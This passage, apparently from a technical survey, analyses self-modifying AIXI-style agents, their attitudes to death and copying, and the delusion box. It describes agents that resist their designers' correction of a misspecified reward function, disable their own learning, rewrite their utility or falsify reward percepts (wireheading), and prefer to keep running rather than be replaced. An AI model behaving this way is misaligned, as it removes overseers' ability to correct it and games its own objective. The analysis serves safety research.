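The ignorant agent makes its first choice using its current payoffs, assuming they will still apply at the second. It expects A to lead to AA, worth 10, and B to lead to an outcome worth at most 1, so it chooses A. By the second choice its payoffs have changed, and it prefers AB, worth 10, to AA, worth −1. It chooses B and ends up with AB, the worst of the four outcomes by its original payoffs.

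The hedonistic agent also starts with A, but it correctly predicts what will follow. It scores the outcome with the payoffs it will have at the time, so it expects a payoff of 10 from AB, although AB is worth −1 by the original payoffs.

The realistic agent uses the original payoffs but predicts that its later self will use the new ones and choose B, whatever it chooses first. Starting with A would give AB, worth −1, and starting with B would give BB, worth 1, so it starts with B. It would have preferred AA, but its later self would not choose A.

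Suppose the agent could block the replacement by giving up some of its payoff. The realistic agent would then be able to reach AA, so it would give up as much as 9, the difference between 10 and 1. The ignorant agent would give up nothing, since it expects 10 in any case. The hedonistic agent would also give up nothing, because AA under the old payoffs and AB under the new ones are both worth 10 to it. If the new payoffs offered at most 4, it would give up as much as 6 to keep the old ones. A hedonistic agent therefore sometimes resists change, but it values its present goals only for the score they are likely to produce.

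### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic agent. Let $u'$ be the utility function that gives 1 to every history, and let $\pi'$ be a policy that selects $u'$ at every step. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$,

$$V^{\text{he},\pi}(h) \le V^{\text{he},\pi'}(h) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the ceiling given in the first section, and $\pi'$ reaches it by making every future utility equal to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a chess agent that expects an average utility of 0.6 per step from honest play values honest play at 6 and the modification at 10. The modification is worth 10 whatever move accompanies it, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose good moves. The theorem shows that modifying is optimal, but it need not be the only optimal choice, since an agent that already expected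 a utility of 1 at every step would gain nothing by it.

Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent values two policies equally if they always choose the same actions in the world, even if they install different successors at one step. The agent forecasts the future as if its present policy will make all later choices, so the successor cannot affect the value. Whether the agent modifies itself therefore depends on how it breaks ties.

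This indifference can be dangerous. If a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, Everitt and colleagues count this as self-modification, because the damage changes how the rover will act. An ignorant rover could plan a short cut over such a rock, because it forecasts the rest of the drive as if its computer were undamaged. It would choose this route even if it saved only a tiny amount of time.

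Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. Write $Q_1^{\text{re}}(h, a)$ for the realistic value of action $a$ after history $h$, judged by the original utility function $u_1$. If the agent's initial policy $\pi_1$ maximises this value, then for every later policy $\pi_t$ that the agent installs, and for whatever percepts it receives,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h, \pi_1(h)).$$

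The agent may rewrite itself many times, but every version acts as well as the first would have, judged by the original utility function.

The proof starts with an agent whose present policy is optimal by $u_1$. Suppose the agent is considering a successor policy that would act badly after one particular percept. Because the model gives every percept some chance of occurring, this successor has a strictly lower expected value than one that always acts well. If the percept has a probability of 0.001 and the bad action would lose 0.5 units of utility, the expected loss is 0.0005 before discounting. An exact maximiser avoids any loss, however small, so it rejects the successor. The policy it installs must therefore also be optimal, and the same argument applies to that policy's choice of successor.

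Theorems 15 and 16 assume that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. The realistic agent therefore refuses harmful changes without any penalty for self-modification. This is an advantage because some modifications are useful, such as rewriting code to reach the same decisions faster, and a designer would find it hard to write a penalty that spared only the useful ones.

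Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's result mainly by dropping his rule about strict improvement. Hibbard showed that there is an optimal policy that never modifies itself, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however the agent breaks ties. This matters for safety because the existence of one safe policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Everitt and colleagues add that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent values keeping its policy as highly as changing it, so a rule against changes that bring no improvement would be enough to stop it from modifying itself.

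Theorem 16 applies only to histories that the agent reaches. Suppose a chess agent never opens by advancing its g-pawn. It could install a successor that plays terribly after that opening, because a flaw in a position that never arises has no effect on the expected value. Everitt and colleagues say that such a flaw should never affect what the agent does. It could matter, though, if a hardware fault made a move that the policy would not have chosen.

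The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the effect of each modification, which a real agent would have to learn, and that the original utility function is the right one. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by $u_1$, the function that the realistic agent maximises, and they admit that its good performance is therefore "nearly tautological". The hedonistic agent performs perfectly by the utility function it has after the change. The theorem therefore gives it no reason to become realistic, although it does give designers a reason to build realistic agents.

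### Heinisch's agents and the Simpleton Gambit

Heinisch had compared similar agents four years earlier. She pictures the utility function as a screen that can show different goals at different times. Agent 1 pursues the goals on the screen now and acts as if they will stay there. Agent 2 anticipates changes and maximises utility as measured at each moment by the goals the screen will show then. Agent 3 judges everything by the goals the screen will show at the end.

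Agent 1 corresponds to the ignorant agent in the paper by Everitt and colleagues, and Agent 2 to the hedonistic one. Agent 3 has no counterpart there. Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities that it predictably will not take, and Agent 3 because it would rewrite its goals whenever it could. That left Agent 2, and Heinisch invited readers to find its flaws.

One reader objected that Agent 2 would also steer itself towards utility functions that are easy to satisfy. Another exchange in the comments led to Agent 4, the realistic agent, which judges the future by its present utility function even though it knows that its later choices will follow a different one. The commenter who proposed it described it as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game against each other. Lattimore and Hutter treated a change of discounting in the same way.

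Heinisch tested the agents on a thought experiment from Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011). In the original version, a Nobel Prize-winning scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation. It will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal for ever, whichever you choose, but it will leave you as intelligent as a stone. Orseau and Ring call this the Simpleton Gambit. They use it to ask whether four variants of AIXI, which respectively seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions and knowledge, would modify themselves to their own detriment.

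In Heinisch's version, an agent that accepts will take the same default action at every later step, and its new utility function will give that action the maximum score. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that the agent expects a utility of 0.6 per step if it declines, for a discounted total of 6. If it accepts, its present utility function gives the default action only 0.1 per step, starting with the step on which it accepts.

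| Heinisch's numbering | Type | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Ignorant | 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5 | 6 | Decline |
| Agent 2 | Hedonistic | 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 | 6 | Accept |
| Agent 3 | Judges in hindsight | 10, if the end is far off | 6 | Accept |
| Agent 4 | Realistic | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 6 | Decline |

Agent 1 makes the right choice by its present goals, but for the wrong reason. It expects to act as before after the operation, so the only loss it predicts is 0.5 on the present step. If accepting yielded 0.61 on that step instead, it would value the offer at 6.01 and accept. It would then receive only 1.51 by its original goals.

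In Heinisch's account, Agent 2 accepts only if the future gain outweighs the present loss, so its choice depends on how patient it is. With $\gamma = 0.5$, accepting is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1 and declining is worth 1.2, so it declines. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues differs slightly, because its new utility function already applies to the step on which it makes the change. That agent would value accepting at 2, so it would accept.

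The result also depends on what the scientist offers. In the table, the operation rewrites the agent's utility function. If it instead made the environment deliver a reward of 1 at every later step, a realistic agent whose utility function reads off the reward would value it at 9.1 and accept. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry describes this second kind of offer and concludes that a utility-maximising agent would accept, because accepting gives the highest possible utility. Theorem 16 does not rule this out, because it is about changes to the utility function. Everitt and colleagues warn that it does not cover an agent that changes the percepts the function receives.

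The LessWrong entry also warns that if the agent is mistaken about the offer, it will be unable to correct the mistake after accepting. Suppose the operation has a probability $p$ of removing the agent's ability to choose without providing the reward, which leaves the agent with a total of 1. The reward maximiser then values accepting at $9.1 - 8.1p$, so it accepts if $p$ is below about 38 per cent. A capable agent might be cautious about such an offer, but it would not refuse on principle.

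### Judging by the current reward function

A designer could try to make a reward maximiser protect its reward function the way a realistic agent protects its utility function. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this method *current-RF optimisation* (RF for "reward function"). They trace it to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved the rewrite is beneficial.

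Write $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ for the reward in state $S_t$ under the reward function in use at time $t$, whose settings are $\Theta_t$. At time $k$, an ordinary reward maximiser and a current-RF agent maximise the expected values of

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

respectively. The ordinary agent gains if it can change $\Theta_t$ to something more generous. The current-RF agent predicts future states and scores them with the reward function it has now, so a more generous function later on adds nothing to the score.

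A current-RF agent can still switch goals if its reward function changes. It might push rocks into a goal area while rocks earn reward, then push them out to make room for diamonds once diamonds earn reward instead. Like the discounters of the previous section, it is inconsistent over time, and the designer has to decide whether the agent should take this into account when it plans. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does *TI-considering* and one that does not *TI-ignoring* (TI stands for "time inconsistency"). They identify the TI-considering agent with the realistic agent of 2016. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its future actions and keep its present reward function, much as the ignorant agent does.

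They illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
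| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds after the correction |

The TI-considering agent resists correction because it foresees that meeting the user would make it collect diamonds, which its present reward function does not reward. The TI-ignoring agent sees no connection between the user and its later choices, so it has no reason to avoid the meeting.

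In the 2016 paper, ignorance was a fault, but here it lets the user correct a mistake. The disadvantage is that a TI-ignoring agent is equally indifferent to accidents, so it would have no reason to avoid a switch that lay on the shortest route to the rocks. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

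Among common learning algorithms, some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, according to the 2021 paper. SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, so the estimates can reflect a change in the agent's behaviour. Q-learning instead uses the best action available, whether or not the agent will take it.

### When changing goals is useful

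The claim that a TI-considering agent will want only to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions, it must carry no information about how the world will develop, and it must score states of the world regardless of what later reward functions are like.

The first of these fails if other agents can see the reward function and respond to it, as in the blackmail case of the previous section. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AGI might also change its utility function to improve its ability to cooperate, make promises or threaten others. If the blackmailer demands 3 units of utility and threatens to destroy 10, an agent that would give in loses 3, while one that has visibly ruled out giving in is not worth threatening and loses nothing.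 The change gains 3 units by the agent's original utility function, so a realistic agent would make it, as long as the new function didn't lead to worse choices elsewhere.

This is consistent with Hibbard's proof, which assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. Omohundro also allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

The second assumption fails if changing the reward function would reveal useful information. A TI-considering agent might change its function to learn from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent would not, because it assumes that its later selves will not observe the change.

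### The costs of realism

The realistic agent protects its original utility function even if the designer made a mistake in writing it. In the two-choice example, it would give up as many as 9 units to stop the payoffs from changing, even if the new payoffs were a correction. Everitt and colleagues say in the 2016 paper that such an agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a function they misspecified. A system that accepts correction is called *corrigible*, and realism makes an agent less corrigible.

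A realistic agent may also switch off its own learning. Suppose an agent is meant to find out whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, and it thinks rocks are 60 per cent likely. Its current utility function gives 0.6 for each rock and 0.4 for each diamond. Tomorrow the user will answer, and the function will then give 1 for each object of the kind the user wants and 0 for each of the other kind. After that, the agent will have time to collect ten objects of one kind.

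If it waits for the answer, it has a 60 per cent chance of collecting ten rocks, worth 6 by its present function, and a 40 per cent chance of collecting ten diamonds, worth 4. The expected value is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. If it disables the update and collects rocks regardless, it gets 6. It therefore disables the update, even though its learning was meant to find out what to collect.

This happens because the designer has written learning as a change of utility function. Suppose instead that the utility function always gives 1 for each object of the kind the user wants, and the agent is uncertain which kind that is. Waiting for the answer is worth 10, because the agent will collect the right objects in either case. Collecting rocks regardless is worth only 6, because there is a 40 per cent chance that they are worthless. This agent prefers to hear the answer, and it can do so without changing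 its utility function.

Everitt and colleagues call this *direct learning* in the 2021 paper. In their grid, a direct learner that knows the user's correction to be trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can. The method requires the designer to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. The agent cannot learn this relation from experience, because it never observes the true reward. If the designer specifies it wrongly, the agent could misinterpret everything the user does. Wanting to know more can also be harmful in itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences.

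Exploration raises a similar problem. Designers often make an agent take occasional random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of its environment. An agent that trusts its current picture expects a random action to be worse on average than the best action it knows. A realistic agent may therefore modify itself to stop exploring, which would make it less likely to discover that its picture was wrong.

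## What does an agent count as its own future?

The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future, but each assumes it has exactly one future. A reward maximiser assumes this too. It adds up the reward it will receive, so its calculation needs a rule for which later recipient counts as the same agent.

In the standard model the rule is implicit. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

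$$V(h,a) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r(e) + \gamma V(hae)\,\bigr]$$

where $e$ runs over the possible next percepts, $r(e)$ is the reward in each, and $V(hae)$ is the value of carrying on from the lengthened history. A reward counts if it arrives in a percept that continues the same history. The formula does not mention a body, a computer or a program.

If a technician moves the chess program and its stored history to another computer overnight, the next percept continues the old sequence, so the agent loses nothing. But if two computers continue the sequence, or if somebody edits the stored history, the formula no longer determines which rewards to count. If nothing continues the sequence, no more rewards are added to the sum.

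### Death as the end of percepts

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

AIXI's beliefs already leave room for such an event. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its percepts, and some of those programs run for ever without producing another one. No algorithm can pick them all out in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing amount,

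$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e P(e \mid h,a),$$

as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent gives itself a 3 per cent chance of dying.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues show that the two models are equivalent if the reward in that state is 0. They add a percept with a reward of 0 to the environment and give it the missing probability. Once this percept appears, it repeats for ever. Every policy has the same value as before, because the change only adds zeros to the sum. An agent with missing probability in its beliefs therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 at every step, although nobody specified that reward. The account of $\gamma$ as a survival chance also assumes that the reward after death is 0.

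### Why the range of rewards matters

Martin and colleagues conclude that, if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action has a value above 0. They also conclude that such an agent takes a fatal action whenever it can if every reward is negative.

Suppose a chess agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ expects an average reward of 0.6 per step. Staying alive is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Staying alive is then worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

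This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. If the constant is $c$, the value of a policy changes by $cD$, where $D$ is the expected discounted number of steps the agent will live. An agent that cannot die has $D = 1/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. If the agent can die, $D$ is larger for policies that keep it alive longer, so a positive $c$ favours survival and a negative $c$ favours death.

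The designer can remove the effect by making death an explicit state in the environment and shifting its reward along with the others. In the example, death would then give a reward of −1 at every step, for a total of −10, and the agent would again prefer to live. The choice of range also matters for an agent that can set its own reward, because the maximum of the lower range is 0, the same as the reward for death without this change.

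Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a safety measure based on negative rewards. An agent built this way would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself further. The researchers acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

### Growing confidence in survival

AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to estimate the risk of death from experience. Suppose it initially gives equal weight to two environments. One carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. The other produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous environment by 0.9, so they fall to about 0.35 to 1 after 10 steps and 0.005 to 1 after 50. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous environment,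 and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise, and that AIXI's estimate of its risk tends to zero along the course of action it actually takes, whatever the true risk. The inference is reasonable for an agent that doesn't know the risk, because few agents would survive 50 steps with a 10 per cent chance of dying at each. But an agent that has survived them by luck will underestimate the danger of its next step, and the more danger it survives, the less effort it will put into protecting itself.

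This confidence covers only the risks the agent has taken. In another example, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gathers evidence that jumping is harmless. It becomes sure that it will live for ever, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with death. A program that stops producing predictions may just be a poor model of a world that continues.

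Their alternative treats the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability among the possible continuations and judges each policy by the worst distribution. The resulting average is a *Choquet integral*, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever, so the value is the same as if the missing probability meant death.

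For other reward ranges, the two interpretations can recommend different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of producing no percept at all. The first step has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If a missing percept means death, always taking the risky action is worth

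$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23,$$

so the agent plays safe. If a missing percept means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest reward from then on. That reward is 1, because this environment has no lower one. The assumption adds another 2/3, which brings the risky policy to 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

The same reasoning removes the suicidal behaviour. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the least favourable continuation is a reward of −1 for ever, so the agent treats the missing probability as the worst available outcome and avoids it. Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the agent's choices, because the rewards in the assumed continuation shift by the same constant.

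Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory, and they accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism. The agent could instead ignore the programs that have stopped predicting and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1, in which case it would assign zero probability to its own death.

### The anvil problem

Even if the missing probability does stand for death, AIXI can represent only that its percepts stop, not that they stop because something has destroyed the machine that does its reasoning. Critics call this the *anvil problem*, after an imagined robot that drops an anvil on its own head because it doesn't realise that its reasoning takes place there.

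*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) attributes the problem to the separation between agent and environment in all of AIXI's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller, and nothing that happens in the game can damage the player's brain.

Nate Soares made this point about an AIXI that runs on a real machine. It might notice that the machine's memory matches its own reasoning. But it would not believe that changing the memory could change the reasoning, so it would give up nothing to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code. It assumes that it will go on acting as AIXI. The ignorant agent of the previous section makes the same assumption.

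A commenter on his argument objected that AIXI's hypotheses include programs that simulate an entire physical world, including a robot that behaves much like AIXI. With enough experience, AIXI should come to favour these programs and so learn which object its percepts come from. The simulation would keep running after the robot was destroyed, but people can also predict events after their own deaths.

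The same commenter later noticed a problem with this reply. If a laser cut the robot in half in one of the simulated worlds, severing its sensors from its motors, the simulated motors would still receive the next action, because AIXI chooses its actions outside the simulation and feeds them in. The commenter remained unsure whether this was the right way to read AIXI's definition.

Another reply is that a designer can give the robot low rewards as pain signals, so that it avoids damage long before it understands what damage is. This should help with injuries that come in degrees, but less with a fatal accident that no pain precedes.

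Soares also described a game in which an agent can make a profitable trade only by rewriting its own code so that it has to keep its side. AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, cannot do this because its actions can't change its code. Connecting its output to its code would make the rewrite possible, but Soares replied that the result would no longer be AIXItl. He added that nobody could say whether the successor it wrote would still have a working model of the world. One commenter proposed running each program that AIXItl wrote and then restoring AIXItl from a backup. That agent could modify itself, but it still wouldn't understand that it could die, and other things in the world could interfere with the backup.

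Soares allowed that some variant of AIXItl might cope with the game, but doubted that patching AIXItl was a good way to study self-modification. Two papers treat the agent as part of the world more formally. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for an agent that the environment itself computes and can modify. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) attempts to turn the informal complaints about AIXI into proofs, concentrating on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

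### Copying and teleportation

An agent's sequence of percepts ends if it dies and splits if it is copied. *The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) models a world with numbered *slots*. Each slot is like a computer that can hold one agent's program and memory. At every step, the environment can delete a slot's contents or copy them into other slots. An agent doesn't know which slot it is in unless its percepts reveal it.

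AIXI's formula doesn't determine which observations belong to an agent's future in such a world. Orseau lists many rules that would do, some of them deliberately odd. An agent could count what its first copy observes, what every agent with exactly the same history observes, or what arrives at step $t$ in the slot whose number is the $t$-th prime. He studies these three:

- A *copy-centred* agent counts the observations of all its copies.
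- A *static slot-centred* agent counts only what arrives in one fixed slot. Orseau compares this slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to raise, with no interest in any other account.
- A *dynamic slot-centred* agent counts what will arrive in the slot it now believes it occupies.

The copy-centred agent cannot give every copy full weight. If the number of copies doubled at every step and $\gamma$ were 0.9, their total weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step, and the sum could be infinite. Orseau therefore divides a total weight of 1 equally among the immediate copies. He calls this choice arbitrary, but it has a large effect on the results.

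*Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) uses these definitions to test which agents would agree to teleportation. In the first experiment, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of $R'$ or have the environment move it to the next slot for a reward of $R$. The copy-centred agent moves whenever $R$ is larger than $R'$. The slot-centred agents refuse any offer as long as $R'$ is above 0. They value moving at 0 because it would leave their own slot empty, which is death by their definition of the future.

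In the second experiment, the environment copies the agent to the next slot but leaves the original in place for one more step before deleting it. The new copy receives $R$ and the original receives 0. A copy-centred agent that accepts every time gives half its weight to the new copy and half to the doomed original. The value $v$ of this policy satisfies

$$v = \tfrac12\,(R + \gamma v) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}.$$

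Staying put for ever is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$. The agent therefore accepts only if

$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ accepts the offer only if it is more than 11 times the reward the agent gets per step for staying. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the offer must be more than 101 times that reward. If rewards cannot exceed 1, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ that receives 0.1 per step will turn down every offer.

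| Agent | Move to another slot | Copy, then delete the original one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | Accepts if $R > R'$ | Accepts only for a much larger $R$ |
| Slot-centred | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ordinary AIXI, after enough experience | Accepts if $R$ is clearly larger | Accepts if $R$ is clearly larger |

Both experiments end with one agent in the new slot and none in the old one. The copy-centred agent treats them so differently because its weighting rule ignores how long each copy will live. At every teleportation, the rule assigns half the weight for all future reward to a copy that lasts one step. A rule that gave more weight to longer-lived copies would reduce how much the agent expects to lose by teleporting.

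Ordinary AIXI accepts both offers for a different reason. Whenever it makes a choice, its history is one of surviving every earlier teleportation and collecting the reward. It never perceives evidence of another copy, so it never expects to be the copy that the environment deletes. The same selection effect makes AIXI increasingly confident of its survival.

A slot-centred agent that has to learn about its environment can develop a stranger preference. Suppose the rewards for staying and moving are equal, and something forces the agent to teleport on a fixed schedule for long enough. The agent considers only environments in which it has always been in its own slot, so it concludes that following the schedule keeps it there. It then follows the schedule forever, because deviating might take it out of its slot. If it had always stayed put, it would continue to do so for the same reason.

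A copy-centred agent counts only successors that the environment copied from it, so a different program installed in its place adds nothing to its value, however much reward that program collects. Orseau's results depend on the simplification that agents cannot affect one another after they separate, which leaves out copies that compete for the same reward.

### When the environment can rewrite memory

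A copy that inherits its original's history can at least take that history as a record of its past. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) ask what happens if the environment can change the record. In their model, the agent treats its memory as its history, but the environment determines what the memory contains.

The agent knows its own policy, so if the record contains an action that its policy would not have chosen, the agent can tell that the record is false. However, an environment can pass this check and still make the agent forget. It lets the agent act normally for several steps, then deletes the later half of those steps and changes the last observation that remains. Every action left in the record is one the agent would have taken. By repeating the procedure, the environment can make the number of forgotten steps grow without limit.

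With a reliable clock, the agent could detect the missing steps but not an invented past of the right length. To fabricate such a past, the environment needs to predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that it could deceive a reward-seeking agent this way any number of times, because such an agent sometimes settles into computable behaviour. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent is too unpredictable to be deceived more than a finite number of times. They don't fully prove either claim, and they note a gap in the second, because the environment might be able to turn a real history into a false one without predicting the agent.

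They do prove that randomness can help. In their example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent takes a different action from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent always takes the same action when its memory is the same, so it never gets the reward. With two actions available, an agent that tosses a coin gets the reward half the time.

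An agent that knows its memory may be false has to work out which environments could have produced that memory. The agent doesn't know how many steps have passed or what it did, so Orseau and Ring average over every sequence of actions it might have taken. They suspect there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

The value for such an agent is defined as the sum of the utilities of the environment's actual outputs, whether or not the agent remembers them. A reward that arrives after the agent has lost all its memories therefore counts in full. Memory affects how well the agent can choose, but not whether a future reward counts as its own.

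### Parfit on concern for later selves

Many people would hesitate to call someone with none of their memories their future self. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Orseau cites as a source for his thought experiments, argues that psychological connection, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. This connection consists of the memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits that carry over from one time to another.

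Parfit discusses a case much like Orseau's second experiment. A scanner sends a person's blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica, but the original remains on Earth with a damaged heart and only days to live. Parfit holds that dying this way is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica has almost all the psychological connections that matter. The copy-centred agent counts the same connections but still demands 11 times the reward, because its rule also gives weight to the original's short future.

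Unlike identity, psychological connection comes in degrees. A person of 70 may share few memories and intentions with the same person at 20. Parfit concludes that it need not be irrational for the 20-year-old to care less about being 70 than about being 30. He bases this discount on the weaker connection, not on time itself. If connection fell by the same fraction every year and concern fell in proportion, the result would be geometric discounting. A program that kept its memory and goals intact would stay fully connected to its future self, so Parfit's argument would give it no reason to discount the distant future.

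Bernard Williams had already described a case against this view in *The Self and the Future* (1970). Someone learns that he will be tortured tomorrow, and then that he will lose all his memories before the torture begins. Learning about the memory loss doesn't seem to make the torture any less frightening. If his fear is reasonable, concern for one's future does not depend only on psychological connection, and the continued existence of the same body may matter too. Parfit replied with a series of imaginary cases that replace a person's body and mind little by little. He argued that no sharp line in the series separates survival from death, so we are wrong to be confident that there must always be a definite answer to whether someone has survived.

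The dispute is about what it is rational for people to care about. What an artificial reward maximiser cares about is determined by the formula it maximises. A designer could weight each later reward by how connected the agent receiving it is to the present one, or count in full any reward that arrives in the right slot. The agent would have no standard outside the formula by which to judge either rule a mistake.

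### Goals that need no self

An agent that maximises a utility function over states of the world doesn't need such a rule. Its formula, given in the first section, scores the state that results from an action, regardless of who is there to observe it. Suppose a machine plants 100 trees a year, and its owner proposes to scrap it and install one that plants 110. If the machine's utility function counts trees, it prefers to be replaced, even if the new machine has different memories, code and location. If it instead maximises a reward of 1 for each tree it plants itself, it values being scrapped at 0 and prefers to keep running.

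The agent with a utility function over states may still protect itself, but only if its survival would lead to more trees. Adding a constant to the utility of every state doesn't change this, because the world still has a state after the agent is gone.

Such an agent needs beliefs about the world after its own destruction, but AIXI has beliefs only about percepts. Wyeth and Hutter partly address this by generalising AIXI to utility functions over histories, including histories that end. The designer can then choose the value of death directly instead of letting the reward range determine it. But a history that ends has no record of what happens afterwards, so two deaths with identical histories receive the same utility even if one leaves a forest behind and the other a desert.

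## Which agents would take over their own reward signal?

An agent that can falsify its own percepts can make its history diverge from the state of the world while it is still alive. The chess agent that rewires its sensor loses the game, but its history records a reward of 1. Rewiring the sensor changes only the input to the agent's utility function, so the theorems about agents that rewrite their goals don't settle whether it would do so.

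### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model the problem with the delusion box. They divide the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's task is, and a box that every observation passes through on its way to the agent. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program $d_t$ for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

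$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box initially passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can give it any other program, such as one that leaves the description of the chessboard alone and changes the reward to 1. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to think the box is as likely to exist as their arguments require. In this part of their paper, they also assume that nothing can destroy the agent.

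The delusion box stands for any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward. A badly chosen reward can cause trouble even without such a shortcut. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to turn in circles. A better reward would fix this problem, but a robot with a delusion box could give itself a perfect score under any reward.

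Ring and Orseau compare four variants of AIXI, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Weight on future steps | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Equal, up to a constant horizon | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, once only | Halves with each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Equal, up to a constant horizon | Yes |
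| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | All on one step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

### How sure the reward seeker has to be

Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $r$ the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. An agent that tries to use the box receives 1 at every step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so its expected reward from trying is at least $P$ per step.

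If the agent doesn't try, it receives $r$ per step if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so not trying is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

| Reward expected without the box, $r$ | Probability above which the agent uses the box |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

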